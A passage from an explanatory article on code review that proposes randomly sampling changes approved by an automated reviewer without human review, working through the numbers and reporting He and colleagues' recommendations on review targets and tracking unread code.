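Reading a random sample of the routine changes would help with both problems. At the rate in He and colleagues' study, ten engineers submit about 440 changes a month, of which about 140 get no human review. If the team read a random 20 of these, each engineer would have two extra changes to read a month. She would stay familiar with parts of the code she would otherwise never see, and the team would find out what the automated reviewer misses. One month's sample is too small to show reliably how often it misses faults, but if 5% of the changes were faulty, a year's sample of 240 would contain about 12 of them.

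He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. They also recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. The company they studied had a target only for merged changes, so an engineer who spent an hour carefully reading a colleague's code did not add to her own count.
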